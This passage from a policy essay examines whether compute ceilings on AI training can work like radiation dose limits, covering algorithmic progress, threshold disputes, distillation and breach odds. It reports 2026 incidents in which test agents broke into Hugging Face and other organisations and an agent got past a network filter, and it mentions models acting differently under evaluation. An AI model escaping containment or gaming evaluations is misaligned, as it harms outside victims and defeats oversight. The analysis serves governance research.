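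Reactor analysts can use failure rates for generators and valves that engineers have measured over many years. They also know the main routes to core damage, though Fukushima showed that they can badly misjudge how likely those routes are. AI analysts would need similar information, but they have no list of routes to catastrophe that anyone considers nearly complete, and they cannot look up how often a safeguard fails against a system more capable than any its designers have tested.

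Choosing the period is also difficult. Reactor targets apply per year, and Koessler and colleagues note that a year might also suit AI companies. But someone might need several years to develop a biological weapon with a model's help, and a one-year estimate would leave that harm out.

### Whether AI will give warnings

All of this assumes that an AI catastrophe would come suddenly, which many people doubt. In *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) object to a narrow focus on single disasters. They expect harm to build up as institutions adopt AI in critical fields, for instance through large-scale discrimination or job losses. Researchers could count such harms and governments could revise the rules, much as they do for radiation. But a ceiling on training compute would be a poor way to limit these harms, because they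 depend mostly on where and how people use a model.

Raman and colleagues nevertheless want limits in place before severe harm occurs. They favour wide safety margins and "good, not perfect" thresholds. They also list deception as a danger, including the possibility that a model behaves differently when it is being evaluated. A developer might then see few warning signs from a dangerous model.

Even a sudden catastrophe might follow smaller failures. Suppose visible warnings would precede it with probability w, and that people would respond well enough to prevent it with probability r. The original risk p then falls to

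p × (1 − w × r).

If warnings come 80% of the time and people respond adequately to half of them, 60% of the risk remains. If each run originally carried a 1% risk, the chance of completing 50 independent runs safely would rise from about 60% to 74%. Warnings therefore help, but they remove most of the danger only if they are reliable and people usually act on them.

In 2026 AI developers received several warnings. In July, OpenAI agents being tested for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Fortune, August 2026), about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part. Hugging Face disclosed the attack three days after it ended, and four days later OpenAI concluded that its own agents had probably been responsible. At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models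 had broken into three organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April (*Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, Anadolu Agency, July 2026), and in September it disclosed a fourth case. Meta and Google have also disclosed cases.

The companies responded within weeks. In *Path to Astra* (September 2026), OpenAI describes pausing part of its reinforcement learning for two weeks and delaying its largest planned run until 28 August. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026), Anthropic describes halting external cybersecurity evaluations and pausing riskier training for several weeks. In late September the White House and six technology companies signed an accord on internal controls and outside auditors, but it relies on the companies to police themselves (*Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police'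 AI development*, Associated Press, September 2026).

These incidents count against the claim that AI offers no chance to learn from error. They did real but limited harm, and the developers reacted much faster than radiation regulators, who needed more than a decade to correct the 1977 estimate. But the victim disclosed the largest attack before the developer had traced it to its own agents, and some of Anthropic's cases came to light months after the tests. The pauses also didn't prevent a recurrence. On 20 September, an OpenAI agent in a training run got past a network filter and contacted an outside chatbot, according to *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (Press Trust of India, September 2026). OpenAI then stopped most work in which its most capable models use tools.

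To learn from these incidents as the NRC learns from near-accidents, a regulator would need to know how often such incidents lead to catastrophe, which nobody can yet estimate. The break-in at Hugging Face might have had a one-in-a-thousand chance of becoming a catastrophe, or one in a billion, depending on what else would have had to fail. A disaster might also happen in a way that does not resemble these incidents. Years of data about agents escaping from tests would be of little help in estimating the chance that a person uses a model to design a pathogen.

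The incidents are more useful for improving containment than for setting a compute ceiling. If break-ins become rarer after companies restrict their agents' network access, regulators can measure the drop and tighten the rules further. To use incident data to justify lowering a ceiling from 10^26 to 10^25 FLOP, they would need to know how often models of each size break out under the same restrictions over the same number of hours.

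## Algorithmic progress changes what a unit of compute buys

Even if regulators had those break-out rates, they would have to measure them again every year, because a developer who uses 10^25 FLOP next year will get a more capable model than one who uses it today. Chemicals do not change in this way. In 1987 the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration cut the workplace air limit for benzene, a solvent that causes leukaemia, from 10 parts per million to 1. Researchers had learned more about the danger, but benzene had not become more toxic. If its toxicity had instead tripled every year, a worker breathing 1 part per million in 1991 would have been in as much danger as one breathing 81 parts per million in 1987, even though the factory still complied with the law.

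The harm from a given radiation dose can change slightly over time. If doctors learn to cure more cancers, a sievert will cause fewer deaths than ICRP's 5% implies, and the old limit will be stricter than intended. The harm that a given amount of compute can lead to changes much faster, and it grows as algorithms improve, so an old compute limit becomes laxer.

### Effective compute

Developers keep finding ways to reach a given capability with less compute, which researchers call algorithmic progress. Effective compute puts old and new training runs on one scale:

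effective compute = C × g^t

If algorithmic efficiency triples every year, a training run of 10^24 FLOP achieves as much as 3 × 10^24 FLOP would have in the reference year after one year, and as much as 9 × 10^24 after two. Developers can therefore build more each year under a ceiling fixed at 10^24 FLOP. To keep the ceiling's effect constant, a treaty body would have to divide it each year by the yearly efficiency gain, which requires knowing that gain.

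A regulator could try measuring results instead of estimating g. *AI #197*, by thezvi, reports that in late 2026 OpenAI published the perplexity of its base models over time and suggested the measure as an aid to pacing AI development. Perplexity restates a model's loss. A perplexity of 8 means that the model's uncertainty about the next word is, on average, equivalent to a choice among eight equally likely words. More compute and better methods both lower perplexity, so it reflects both. But before training, a developer can only predict perplexity, and post-training can make a model much more useful without lowering it.

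### Estimates of the yearly gain

*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) reports estimates of g from 3 to 60 a year. MIRI, where Barnett works, published the highest. The estimates differ so much largely because researchers measured different things.

Anson Ho and colleagues produced the figure of 3 in 2024, from more than 200 results for language models released between 2012 and 2023. They fitted a scaling law that allowed compute and data to become more useful each year. The compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months, which makes g about 2.8. Their 95% interval was 5 to 14 months, or a g between 5.3 and 1.8. Since they measured only how well models predict text, the estimate leaves out most of the gains from post-training.

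In December 2025, Ho and other colleagues combined scores from many benchmarks into a single scale of capability and estimated g at about 6, with a range from 1 to 50. A higher figure is unsurprising because post-training and better-chosen data also improve benchmark scores. The range is wide partly because outsiders have to guess the training compute of many recent models.

MIRI's figure of 16 to 60, from the same month, is for catching up with a capability that some model already has. Unlike the first developer, later ones can train on the earlier model's outputs, copy published methods, and tune their models for the standard tests. Part of the measured gain therefore comes from the compute that someone else used to train the larger model.

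Comparisons between individual models can give very different values of g. Llama-3 8B, which Meta released about seven months after Falcon 180B, did better than Falcon with about a fifth of the compute. At that pace g would be about 15. But Meta's largest Llama 2 model, released shortly before Falcon 180B, had nearly matched Falcon with less than a quarter of its compute. Llama-3 8B came out nine months after that model and used only about 14% less compute, which would make g about 1.2. Much of the difference between Falcon and Llama-3 8B therefore came from Falcon's inefficiency.

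Which estimate a drafter should use depends on the danger in question. Under MIRI's draft, developers could keep learning from existing models trained far above 10^24 FLOP, so the catch-up rate is the relevant one for abilities those models already have. The slower rates seem more appropriate for abilities that no model has reached, because developers have no model to learn them from. An effective ceiling would also stop the supply of stronger models to learn from, so fast catch-up could not continue indefinitely.

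### How long a margin lasts

Suppose a catastrophe would take m times as much compute as the ceiling allows, with the methods that exist when the ceiling comes into force. The margin has gone once methods have improved by the same factor, that is, when g^t = m. Solving for t gives

lifetime of the margin = ln(m) / ln(g).

| Yearly gain, g | Fivefold margin | Hundredfold margin | Thousandfold margin |
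|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.5 years | 4.2 years | 6.3 years |
| 6 | 0.9 years | 2.6 years | 3.9 years |
| 16 | 0.6 years | 1.7 years | 2.5 years |
| 60 | 0.4 years | 1.1 years | 1.7 years |

A toxicologist who divides a dose by 100 gets a safety margin that still holds decades later, but algorithmic progress would use up the same margin in a compute ceiling within one to four years. If g, the factor by which algorithmic efficiency multiplies each year, could be anywhere from 1 to 50, the hundredfold margin could last anywhere from 14 months to forever. Each further tenfold cut in the ceiling adds only about 2.1 years at g = 3, 1.3 years at g = 6 and under seven months at g = 60.

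If algorithmic efficiency triples each year (g = 3), then after 6.3 years a developer obeying MIRI's limit of 10^24 FLOP could train a model that would have needed 10^27 FLOP, Aguirre's limit, at the start. The fivefold column roughly matches the gap between MIRI's limit and the compute used to train gpt-oss-120B. Algorithmic progress would close that gap in five months to a year and a half. The ceiling would then no longer keep new models below the best of 2025, though that would not in itself be a disaster.

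Some of the margin would disappear before inspectors started work. Over the one or two years that MIRI allows for an agreement to come into force, methods would improve by a factor of 3 to 9 at g = 3, and 6 to 36 at g = 6. At g = 60, the factor would be 60 to 3,600, more than the gap between the two ceilings.

The highest rate should not be projected very far. At g = 60, a margin that lasts ten years would require a ceiling 6 × 10^17 times lower than the danger level. If the danger level is 10^27 FLOP, the ceiling would be under two billion operations, which a phone completes in less than a second. Training a dangerous model must take some minimum amount of computation, and progress will slow as developers approach it. But no one knows what that minimum is, and it could easily be too small for inspectors to monitor.

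### Why a low ceiling might erode more slowly

The formula for effective compute assumes that a better method saves the same proportion of compute in a small run as in a large one. Gundlach and colleagues found in 2025 that this is often wrong. The 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues implied that better algorithms had made training about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues retrained small models with and without the main innovations of those years, and could account for less than a tenfold gain. They estimated from published work that other innovations added less than another tenfold. Most of the remainder came from the move from an older design, the LSTM, to the transformer, whose advantage grows with the amount of compute used.

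Suppose a new design saves a factor of 10 at 10^20 FLOP, and the saving grows with the fifth root of compute. It would save a factor of about 63 at MIRI's ceiling of 10^24 FLOP and about 250 at Aguirre's ceiling of 10^27 FLOP. The same discovery would therefore reduce the margin under Aguirre's ceiling by a factor four times as large as under MIRI's.

For models as small as the ones in those experiments, the difference is large. A hundredfold gain over 11 years is a g of only about 1.5, so a hundredfold margin would have lasted that whole time. I would not assume that MIRI's ceiling would erode as slowly, because a run of 10^24 FLOP is far larger than the experiments, and a developer who stays below that limit can already use the transformer. The catch-up estimates also suggest faster erosion, since they come largely from modest models that match what much larger ones did a year or so before.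 Slower erosion at 10^24 is possible and would favour a low ceiling, but I would not build it into the margin.

### Whether a ceiling would slow the research

Researchers need compute to test new methods, so a compute ceiling might slow the algorithmic progress that undermines it. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, examined how much compute such research had needed in the past. He listed 36 pre-training improvements used in two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, including those inherited from earlier versions. Where the original publication of an improvement gave enough detail, he added up the compute used to train all the models for it. He also estimated the total speed of the hardware.

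The experiments were small. Those in the paper that introduced the transformer took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP on one machine with eight chips. FlashAttention, a faster way to compute a central step of the transformer, took about 6 × 10^20 FLOP. Nine of the 36 innovations took almost no compute, because they were more efficient ways of doing the same mathematics and could be checked without training a whole model. Some did need a lot of hardware at once, such as ZeRO, a method for spreading training over many chips, which required the equivalent of about 50 H100s.

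Barnett then counted how many of the innovations would have been possible under various caps. About half would have been possible if regulators had limited researchers to the compute used to train GPT-2, a language model from 2019, and about half under a limit of eight H100 chips. Barnett concludes that caps alone would probably not slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

His caps are much stricter than the proposed ceilings. They limit a researcher's total compute in a given period, or total hardware, whereas MIRI's ceiling limits single training runs. A single run at 10^24 FLOP could use 25,000 times as much compute as all the experiments in the transformer paper. Those experiments would have fallen well below MIRI's monitoring threshold of 10^22 FLOP, so inspectors would not have known about them.

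If a cap removed half of all progress, measured on a logarithmic scale, a g of 3 would fall to √3, or about 1.7, and every margin in the table would last twice as long. Ruling out half of the innovations would not necessarily halve progress, because some innovations are worth far more than others and Barnett did not estimate the value of each. The transformer, which accounts for most of the gain in Gundlach and colleagues' analysis, would have been possible under either of Barnett's caps.

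Barnett's figures probably understate the compute that successful research requires. Publications seldom report failed experiments, and later researchers may have used much more compute to show that a method still worked in large models. He also had no data from companies that keep their methods secret, and he left out post-training. Excluding innovations that needed almost no compute, the amount used for a typical innovation has been growing by a factor of about 2.5 a year (95% interval 1.9 to 3.4). If that growth continued, by 2028 the median innovation would use about 10^24 FLOP and the median hardware would be about 1,000 H100s, and caps at those levels might have some effect.

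Researchers who were short of compute would stop unpromising experiments earlier and run the rest on a smaller scale. Barnett thinks they might also turn to methods that suit small models. That would be awkward for a treaty body, because a compute ceiling becomes less effective as small models improve. A country outside the treaty would not be slowed much, because its existing hardware is probably enough for this kind of research. Barnett says the same of countries that face American export controls.

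### More models pass a fixed number each year

A fixed compute ceiling becomes too lax as training methods improve. Developers also buy more chips every year, so runs large enough to reach the ceiling, which only the richest could once afford, become common.

*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts how many publicly available models would exceed the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP and an American threshold of 10^26.

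| Threshold | April 2025 | End of 2028, median forecast | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | about 30 | 165 | 103 to 306 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 2 | 81 | 45 to 148 |

These numbers rest on a projection that the computation devoted to AI will grow about fourfold a year. The forecast assigns 40% of it to training models for release in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in the two years after. It divides the training share among large and small models in the proportions seen between 2017 and 2023. In 2023, models within a factor of ten of the largest took about 90% of training compute. The forecast is sensitive to how much of the total goes to the single largest run, which ranges from 5% to 50% in the projections. It may also be too low, because its database includes only notable models, such as those that are widely cited or very expensive.

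These forecasts assume no ceiling. For a trigger such as the EU's, they imply more reports for officials to read. For a ceiling of 10^25 FLOP, they roughly indicate how many models the law would prevent, and so how many developers would have a reason to want it changed.

Kumar and Manning also tried a relative threshold, which covers any model within a factor of ten of the largest run to date. The median forecast then stays at 14 to 16 new models a year through 2028. This would suit a trigger meant to pick out the leaders. It could not serve as a ceiling, because a limit that rises with the largest run never stops anyone from training a larger one.

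Barnett reports that the computation a dollar buys grows by a factor of about 1.3 a year, so the 10^26 FLOP training run that Heim and Koessler priced at about $70 million in 2024 would cost about $25 million four years later. If methods also improve threefold a year, the cost of a model with the same capability falls by a factor of 3.9 each year, reaching about $300,000 after four years. A lawmaker who wants to regulate only the leading companies should therefore raise the compute threshold as computation gets cheaper, but one who is worried about what that model can do should lower it as methods improve.

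### The 10^25 dispute in the United States

This difference was central to an American argument in the autumn of 2026. In October, Politico reported that Anthropic had been showing members of Congress a draft bill on AI safety. Anthropic said the draft represents the proposals in its June 2026 framework, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*.

Anthropic (2026) recommends that the law cover only developers whose models take more than 10^25 FLOP to train and who either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Covered developers would have to test their models for catastrophic risks, publish the results and bring in outside evaluators. The 10^25 FLOP threshold helps determine which developers must meet these requirements, but it doesn't limit how much compute they may use.

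David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, criticised the bill's proposed threshold of 10^25 FLOP in a post on X on 17 October, opening with the question of whether 10^25 was still the frontier. He wrote that some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but that the draft would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", as quoted in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). He returned to the subject on 30 November, the day Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for federal legislation. According to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026), Sacks said that the threshold was about one-hundredth of the roughly 10^27 FLOP used to train leading models, and that the costs would be harder for smaller developers to bear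 than for large laboratories.

Sacks is right that 10^25 FLOP no longer distinguishes frontier models from others, and the model-count forecast supports him. His conclusion about startups is weaker, because under the framework a startup with a model above 10^25 FLOP would have no duties until its AI revenue or research budget reached the financial thresholds. If the bill keeps that test, it could cover most of Silicon Valley only if most companies there reached those thresholds.

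A hundredfold gap from the frontier doesn't make a model safe either. With g = 3, a model trained with 10^25 FLOP in late 2026 would be roughly as capable as one trained with 9 × 10^25 FLOP two years earlier. Anthropic bases its scope on the amount of compute it currently believes is needed to train a potentially dangerous model. It adds that this amount may fall, that a capability-based threshold may then make sense, and that an agency should review the criteria at least once a year. Sacks and Anthropic can each be right by their own standard, because Sacks compares the number with what the leading developers are doing, while Anthropic compares it with a level of danger.

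In Anthropic's fullest public defence of the draft, Anthony Cimino, who leads its federal affairs team, answered four criticisms about the bill's effect on state laws, the government's power to block a model, the amount of death or damage that counts as catastrophic, and whether Anthropic had learned enough from the summer's incidents. None was about the FLOP count, and the "risk thresholds" he discusses are the death and damage figures. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, by thezvi, quotes his answers and disputes them.

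Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, had warned a year earlier that criteria based on training compute "may quickly become out of date" and that a regulator might find them difficult to update. They would have the law cover large AI developers, whatever models they train. Anthropic's financial test partly does this. It is a sensible fix for a threshold that triggers regulation, since the biggest spenders will usually have the most capable models, but it would make a ceiling ineffective. As methods improve, a small company may be able to afford a dangerous training run, and a prohibition that applied only to large companies would leave that run legal.

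### Whether regulation would have to widen without limit

Some opponents of AI regulation think falling training costs make it unworkable. To keep the same control over systems of a given power, they argue, regulators would have to watch more companies and countries every year, with no obvious stopping point. A treaty between the United States and China might cover everyone who can build a dangerous system today, but more countries would soon have to join. Inspectors would start with specialised chips in large data centres and end up monitoring ordinary computers. Because there is no clear line between AI and other software, the rules might eventually cover most programs. An international body enforcing them would need extensive power to compel governments, which governments have rarely granted.

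Radiation regulators do not face this kind of expansion. A cobalt-60 source loses half its activity every 5.3 years, so it needs less shielding as it ages.

The opponents consider a milder regime that would regulate only the most powerful systems at any time and let the rules for weaker ones lapse. This could work if the strongest systems kept the weaker ones in check. But if the rules held the leaders back, others would catch up, and the number of regulated developers would grow anyway.

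Advocates of a ceiling largely accept that algorithmic progress weakens it. Barnett writes that if methods keep improving, monitoring compute will probably become infeasible eventually, for example once a single consumer graphics card is enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model. He proposes lowering the ceiling as methods improve and restricting research that would make it ineffective. He thinks that without some limits on research, governments probably could not restrain AI for more than a few months.

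To keep what developers can build constant, a treaty body would have to lower its compute ceiling as training methods improved. A ceiling of 10^24 FLOP would have to fall to 10^21 once methods had improved a thousandfold, which would take roughly 6.3 years if they improved by a factor of g = 3 each year, 3.9 years at g = 6 and 1.7 years at g = 60. A powerful consumer graphics card that sustains 6 × 10^13 FLOP per second can complete 10^21 FLOP in a little over six months, so enforcing the ceiling after that would mean monitoring home computers. If limits on research cut progress to half its logarithmic pace, all three periods would double, and if they stopped progress altogether, the ceiling would never have to fall.

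Regulation has to widen indefinitely only if research continues without limit, so the disagreement is about whether governments could restrain research. Barnett thinks they have one advantage, which is that few people can currently advance the frontier, and a government could hardly recruit many of them for a secret programme without anyone noticing. Inspectors could track these researchers and interview them regularly. He acknowledges that researchers might move to a country that refuses to cooperate, and that states might keep inspectors out of classified programmes. Controls on human researchers will also achieve far less if AI systems learn to do the research themselves, and such systems could improve training methods without another large training run.

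The opponents also doubt that the extra years would be used well. They see little sign that researchers are close to much better ways of controlling powerful AI, and they think people mostly learn to control things by working with examples, which would be unavailable under a ceiling. Advocates want the time mainly so that governments can still choose to stop later, and Barnett considers algorithmic progress almost impossible to reverse. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year (g = 3), a government that waited three years would have to set its ceiling 27 times lower to get the same protection. At g = 6, the ceiling would have to be 216 times lower.

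## Developers adapt to the rule

All of this erosion would happen even if no developer thought about the ceiling. Heim and Koessler describe such efficiency gains as natural progress rather than circumvention. But a ceiling would also give developers a new reason to improve capability through whatever the law doesn't count.

Plant managers can respond to a dose limit by installing shielding, which prevents harm, or by rotating more staff through the same job, which spreads the harm over more people. Neither response changes what a millisievert does to a cell. AI developers, however, can increase how much each operation adds to a model's abilities, and a compute ceiling would give them an incentive to do so.

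### How firms responded to earlier limits

In 2016 the European Union decided to restrict bisphenol A (BPA), a chemical that disrupts hormones, in the heat-sensitive paper used for till receipts. The restriction took effect in January 2020, and many manufacturers prepared for it by switching to the chemically similar bisphenol S (BPS). According to the European Chemicals Agency's *The use of bisphenol A and its alternatives in thermal paper* (2020), the amount of BPA in paper sold in the EU fell by 45% in 2019, from 3,304 to 1,810 tonnes, while the amount of BPS rose by 66%, from 1,476 to 2,454 tonnes.

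*Bisphenol S and F* (Rochester and Bolden, 2015) had already reviewed 32 studies of the likely substitutes. In laboratory tests that compared BPS directly with BPA, BPS imitated the hormone oestrogen about 0.32 times as strongly on average, with results from 0.01 to 0.90. If a tonne of BPS counts as 0.32 tonnes of BPA, the total fell by 31% in 2019 instead of 45%. At the highest ratio, 0.90, it fell by only 13%. These percentages are rough, because activity in a cell culture is a poor measure of harm to cashiers. They suggest that the restriction did some good, but less than the BPA figures alone would imply. *Time Patterns in Internal Human Exposure Data* reports that Germany has since proposed restricting BPA together with other bisphenols that disrupt hormones.

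In 2015 Volkswagen admitted that it had installed software in diesel cars to help them pass emissions tests. The software recognised an official test and turned up the pollution controls while it lasted. American regulators found that the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides on the road. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

Firms can also adapt by staying just below a threshold. Many French labour laws begin to apply when a firm has 50 employees. *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen, 2016) examined French firms between 1995 and 2007 and found a cluster just below 50 employees and a sharp drop in the number of firms at 50. It estimated that the laws' cost to firms was equivalent to a 2.3% tax on labour. Firms will apparently give up growth to avoid even a modest burden, although some in the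 cluster may have under-reported their staff.

AI companies have already adapted to a hardware rule in the same way. American export controls ban the sale of the most powerful AI chips to China. According to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*, Chinese firms bought more than a million Nvidia graphics cards in 2026 and used them for AI. Cards of this kind are normally used for games and design, and they fall just under the limits.

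### Where the money goes when compute is capped

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to break down once officials use it for control. A compute ceiling relies on the regularity that models trained with more compute are usually more capable. Researchers observed this among developers who had no legal reason to economise on compute, and who presumably divided their money between chips, data and research according to what each would add. If the law forbids more training compute, developers have to spend any additional money on something else.

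At the 2024 prices that Heim and Koessler used, a training run of 10^24 FLOP costs about $700,000 in hardware time and one of 10^27 about $700 million. Suppose a company has $100 million to spend on a model. Under a ceiling of 10^24 FLOP, the largest training run allowed would leave it more than $99 million for cleaner data, problems written by experts, research into methods, and hardware that lets the finished model run longer on each question. A ceiling of 10^27 would not affect the company, because it couldn't afford a run that large.

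MIRI's draft would block some of this spending, since it limits post-training and restricts research that would make the ceiling ineffective. Developers would still look for other ways to spend the money, though, and treaty drafters would have to restrict each one, not just foresee it. The French proposal behind the EU's BPA restriction had already identified the alternatives to BPA, but the EU did not restrict BPS along with it.

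A ceiling would also make compute less informative. If 50 developers all train at 9.9 × 10^23 FLOP to stay just inside a limit of 10^24, any difference in capability between their models comes entirely from factors the limit doesn't cover. Inspectors could confirm that all 50 had complied and still not know which model deserved attention.

Developers began shifting towards other methods with no ceiling in place. American AI companies now spend more than half of their computing resources on techniques related to reinforcement learning, up from a twentieth in early 2024, according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*. They made this change for ordinary commercial reasons, not to evade a rule, but it shows that developers can redirect about half of their computing resources in under three years. Governments might need longer than that to amend a treaty.

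It is less clear how much a developer could gain by letting a finished model work for longer. Barnett treats this as a possible threat to training thresholds, but adds that if a model needs a lot of inference compute to become dangerous, perhaps only large clusters could supply it, and inspectors would already be watching those.

### Learning from stronger models

The best evidence about how developers can gain capability in ways a compute count doesn't capture comes from companies that have too few chips. Like a developer under a ceiling, they have an incentive to get as much as possible from limited compute. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) examines three ways such companies might make up for having a tenth of their rivals' compute.

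Developers with less compute could invent better methods faster than their rivals, but Epoch doubts this because experiments also need compute and the richest companies can pay for the best researchers. Developers with less compute could also copy other companies' methods. Several companies produced reasoning models within months of OpenAI's o1, some with several times less training compute. But rich companies copy too, and a company that learns of a method on the day of its release still needs perhaps three months to train a model with it.

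Distillation from stronger models looks more useful. When DeepSeek trained smaller models on the outputs of its R1, their gain on graduate-level science questions matched the gain from using several times as much pre-training compute. On a mathematics test, it matched the gain from using at least a hundred times as much. Epoch distrusts the larger figure because it depends so much on the test. It guesses that, over a broad range of abilities, distillation reduces the compute needed several-fold but probably not tenfold.

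Smaller student models benefit less from distillation. R1 scored 79.8% on a mathematics competition, while a student with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6%, one with 7 billion scored 55.5% and one with 1.5 billion scored 28.9%. Distilled models may also do well mainly on the tests their developers had in mind. IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks* adds that a teacher's outputs can interact unpredictably with what the student has already learned and do not always improve the student.

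In December 2026 the newsletter ChinaTalk estimated that Chinese developers are 6 to 7 months behind American ones and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't follow American work. These estimates depend on three assumptions.

- Chinese models trail by about seven months. This is Epoch's average, and it dates models by their public release. American companies often hold their best models back for months, so ChinaTalk's author thinks the true lead is about two months longer, but the headline figures leave this out.
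- The leading American companies have about 16 times as much compute as the Chinese ones. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, calculated from past trends that this advantage alone should be worth a lead of about 13 months.
- Distillation recovers about 6.5 of those months. The institute based this on sparse evidence, including the experiments with R1.

If a 16-fold compute advantage is worth 13 months and the time gained grows with the logarithm of compute, then 6.5 months corresponds to a fourfold advantage. 80,000 Hours likewise compares the benefit of distillation to having four times as many chips. This fits Epoch's "several-fold" estimate, but the two estimates aren't independent because both rely partly on R1.

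The figures also match suspiciously well. Subtracting 6.5 months for distillation from a 13-month lead leaves the 6.5 months that people observe, but better Chinese research could account for the same reduction. ChinaTalk rejects that explanation for the reasons Epoch gives. Sokhansanj (2026), in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, is less sure that distillation matters so much. DeepSeek's models are among China's strongest, yet Anthropic reported in February that DeepSeek had made about 150,000 exchanges with Claude models, compared with 3.4 million by Moonshot and 13 million by MiniMax, two other Chinese developers.

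Other estimates are lower than ChinaTalk's. Saif Khan, a policy researcher quoted by Hindustan Times, thinks a gap of three to six months could almost double without distillation. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* gives nine months as the gap that could result from recent restrictions.

Those restrictions will partly test how much distillation matters. Anthropic says its new defences have cut the data that distillers collect by 90–99%. If distillation matters as much as ChinaTalk believes, Chinese models should fall noticeably further behind in 2027. But the United States has also made it harder for Chinese companies to rent chips abroad, which could widen the gap by itself.

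MIRI's draft leaves existing models in use, so developers could keep distilling them under a worldwide ceiling of 10^24 FLOP. The estimated fourfold gain would make a training run at that ceiling worth about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, roughly the compute used to train DeepSeek-R1. Heim and Koessler's estimate of a 5- to 20-fold gain from post-training in general would raise this figure further, but multiplying the two gains would overstate the total because distillation is often part of post-training. Blocking access to the original teacher model wouldn't necessarily help, because once one developer has copied an ability, others can copy it from that developer's model, as the think tank CNAS (2026) points out.

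However, copying mostly helps a developer catch up, and this limit favours the ceiling. If nobody trains stronger models, followers eventually run out of things to learn. ChinaTalk argues on these grounds that Chinese progress would also slow if American companies slowed down. Likewise, a country that refused to join a compute treaty would keep its chips and everything already published, but it would have to find the next advances by itself.

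### How many breaches a limit can survive

A dose limit doesn't need perfect compliance to protect nearly everyone. Suppose 200 workplaces each have a 0.5% chance per year of a breach in which ten workers receive 80 mSv more than they should. On average there is one breach a year, with a total excess dose of 0.8 person-sieverts. At a 4% risk of death per sievert, that causes about 0.03 deaths a year, or one every 30 years.

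Even fraud on Volkswagen's scale did limited damage compared with a global catastrophe. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Harvard estimated that excess pollution from the company's cars caused about 59 early deaths in the United States between 2008 and 2015.

Suppose 200 developers can train a dangerous model, and each has a 0.5% chance per year of breaching a compute ceiling. The chance that all of them comply for a year is 0.995^200, or about 37%, which leaves a 63% chance of at least one breach.

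| Capable developers | At least one breach in a year | At least one breach in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.5% | 22% |
| 20 | 9.5% | 63% |
| 200 | 63% | over 99.99% |

To keep the yearly chance of any breach among 200 developers to 1%, each developer would have to keep its own chance to about one in 20,000. That is a hundredth of the failure rate allowed by 99.5% compliance, which would satisfy most factory inspectors.

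These numbers are invented, and the calculation assumes that developers break the rule independently. If they all broke it in the same years, perhaps because a war had destroyed the treaty, the chance of at least one breach in a given year would be only 0.5%, but all 200 developers would break the rule at once. If one breach tempted others to follow, the chance would fall between 0.5% and the figure for independent breaches. Not every breach would cause a catastrophe. If one in ten did, the yearly chance of a catastrophe among 200 independent developers would be 9.5%.

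A breach of a compute ceiling is also hard to end. An overexposed worker can stay away from the radiation source, and the dose doesn't spread to other people. A finished model is software that can be copied, and Barnett notes that the parameters of the leading open models take up only about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. A government that deleted an illegal model might be unable to prove to its rivals that it had kept no copy. A few chips could run that copy, even if the model had taken 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train.

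### How well compute rules resist evasion

Heim and Koessler argued, against Hooker, that a developer who cuts compute to escape a rule usually gets a weaker model. They contrast compute with benchmark scores, which a company might lower without making the model much less capable. Volkswagen's engineers did something similar when they lowered emissions in tests but not on the road. A training run has to perform its operations on physical chips, so a false report doesn't reduce the compute it needs.

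Heim and Koessler's point is a strong defence of a compute threshold that triggers a reporting duty. By the institute's conversion of compute into months, a developer who trained with a tenth as much compute to avoid the duty would fall about 11 months behind, and few companies would accept that delay to avoid reporting. A ceiling changes the choice, because every law-abiding developer has to stay below it and they compete on everything else. Their point then shows that developers lose some capability under a ceiling, but it doesn't rule out their regaining it in other ways.

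With a ceiling of 10^24 FLOP, developers could probably recover much of the lost capability. Many stronger models already exist for them to learn from, and the estimated gains from distillation and post-training are about as large as the gap between models at the ceiling and the near-frontier models of 2025. With a ceiling of 10^27 FLOP, the leading developers would have few if any stronger models to imitate. The defence is stronger at this level, although post-training and longer inference would still add to the capability of a model trained at the ceiling.

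Defenders also reply that a large training run is difficult to hide. Transformer's late-2024 defence of triggers, *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, calls secret frontier training "vanishingly unlikely" because it is hard to imagine a company spending hundreds of millions of dollars on a model while lying to the government about it and running a good chance of being caught.

A training run of 10^24 FLOP would take 16 H100 chips about 730 days, according to MIRI, so about 117 chips could finish it in 100 days. At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including the server and cooling, they would draw about 160 kilowatts. A run of 10^27 FLOP in the same time would take about 117,000 chips and 160 megawatts, more electricity than 100,000 American homes use. Utilities, chip suppliers and analysts of satellite images would all have a chance to notice the larger cluster, but the smaller one could fit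 in a single room.

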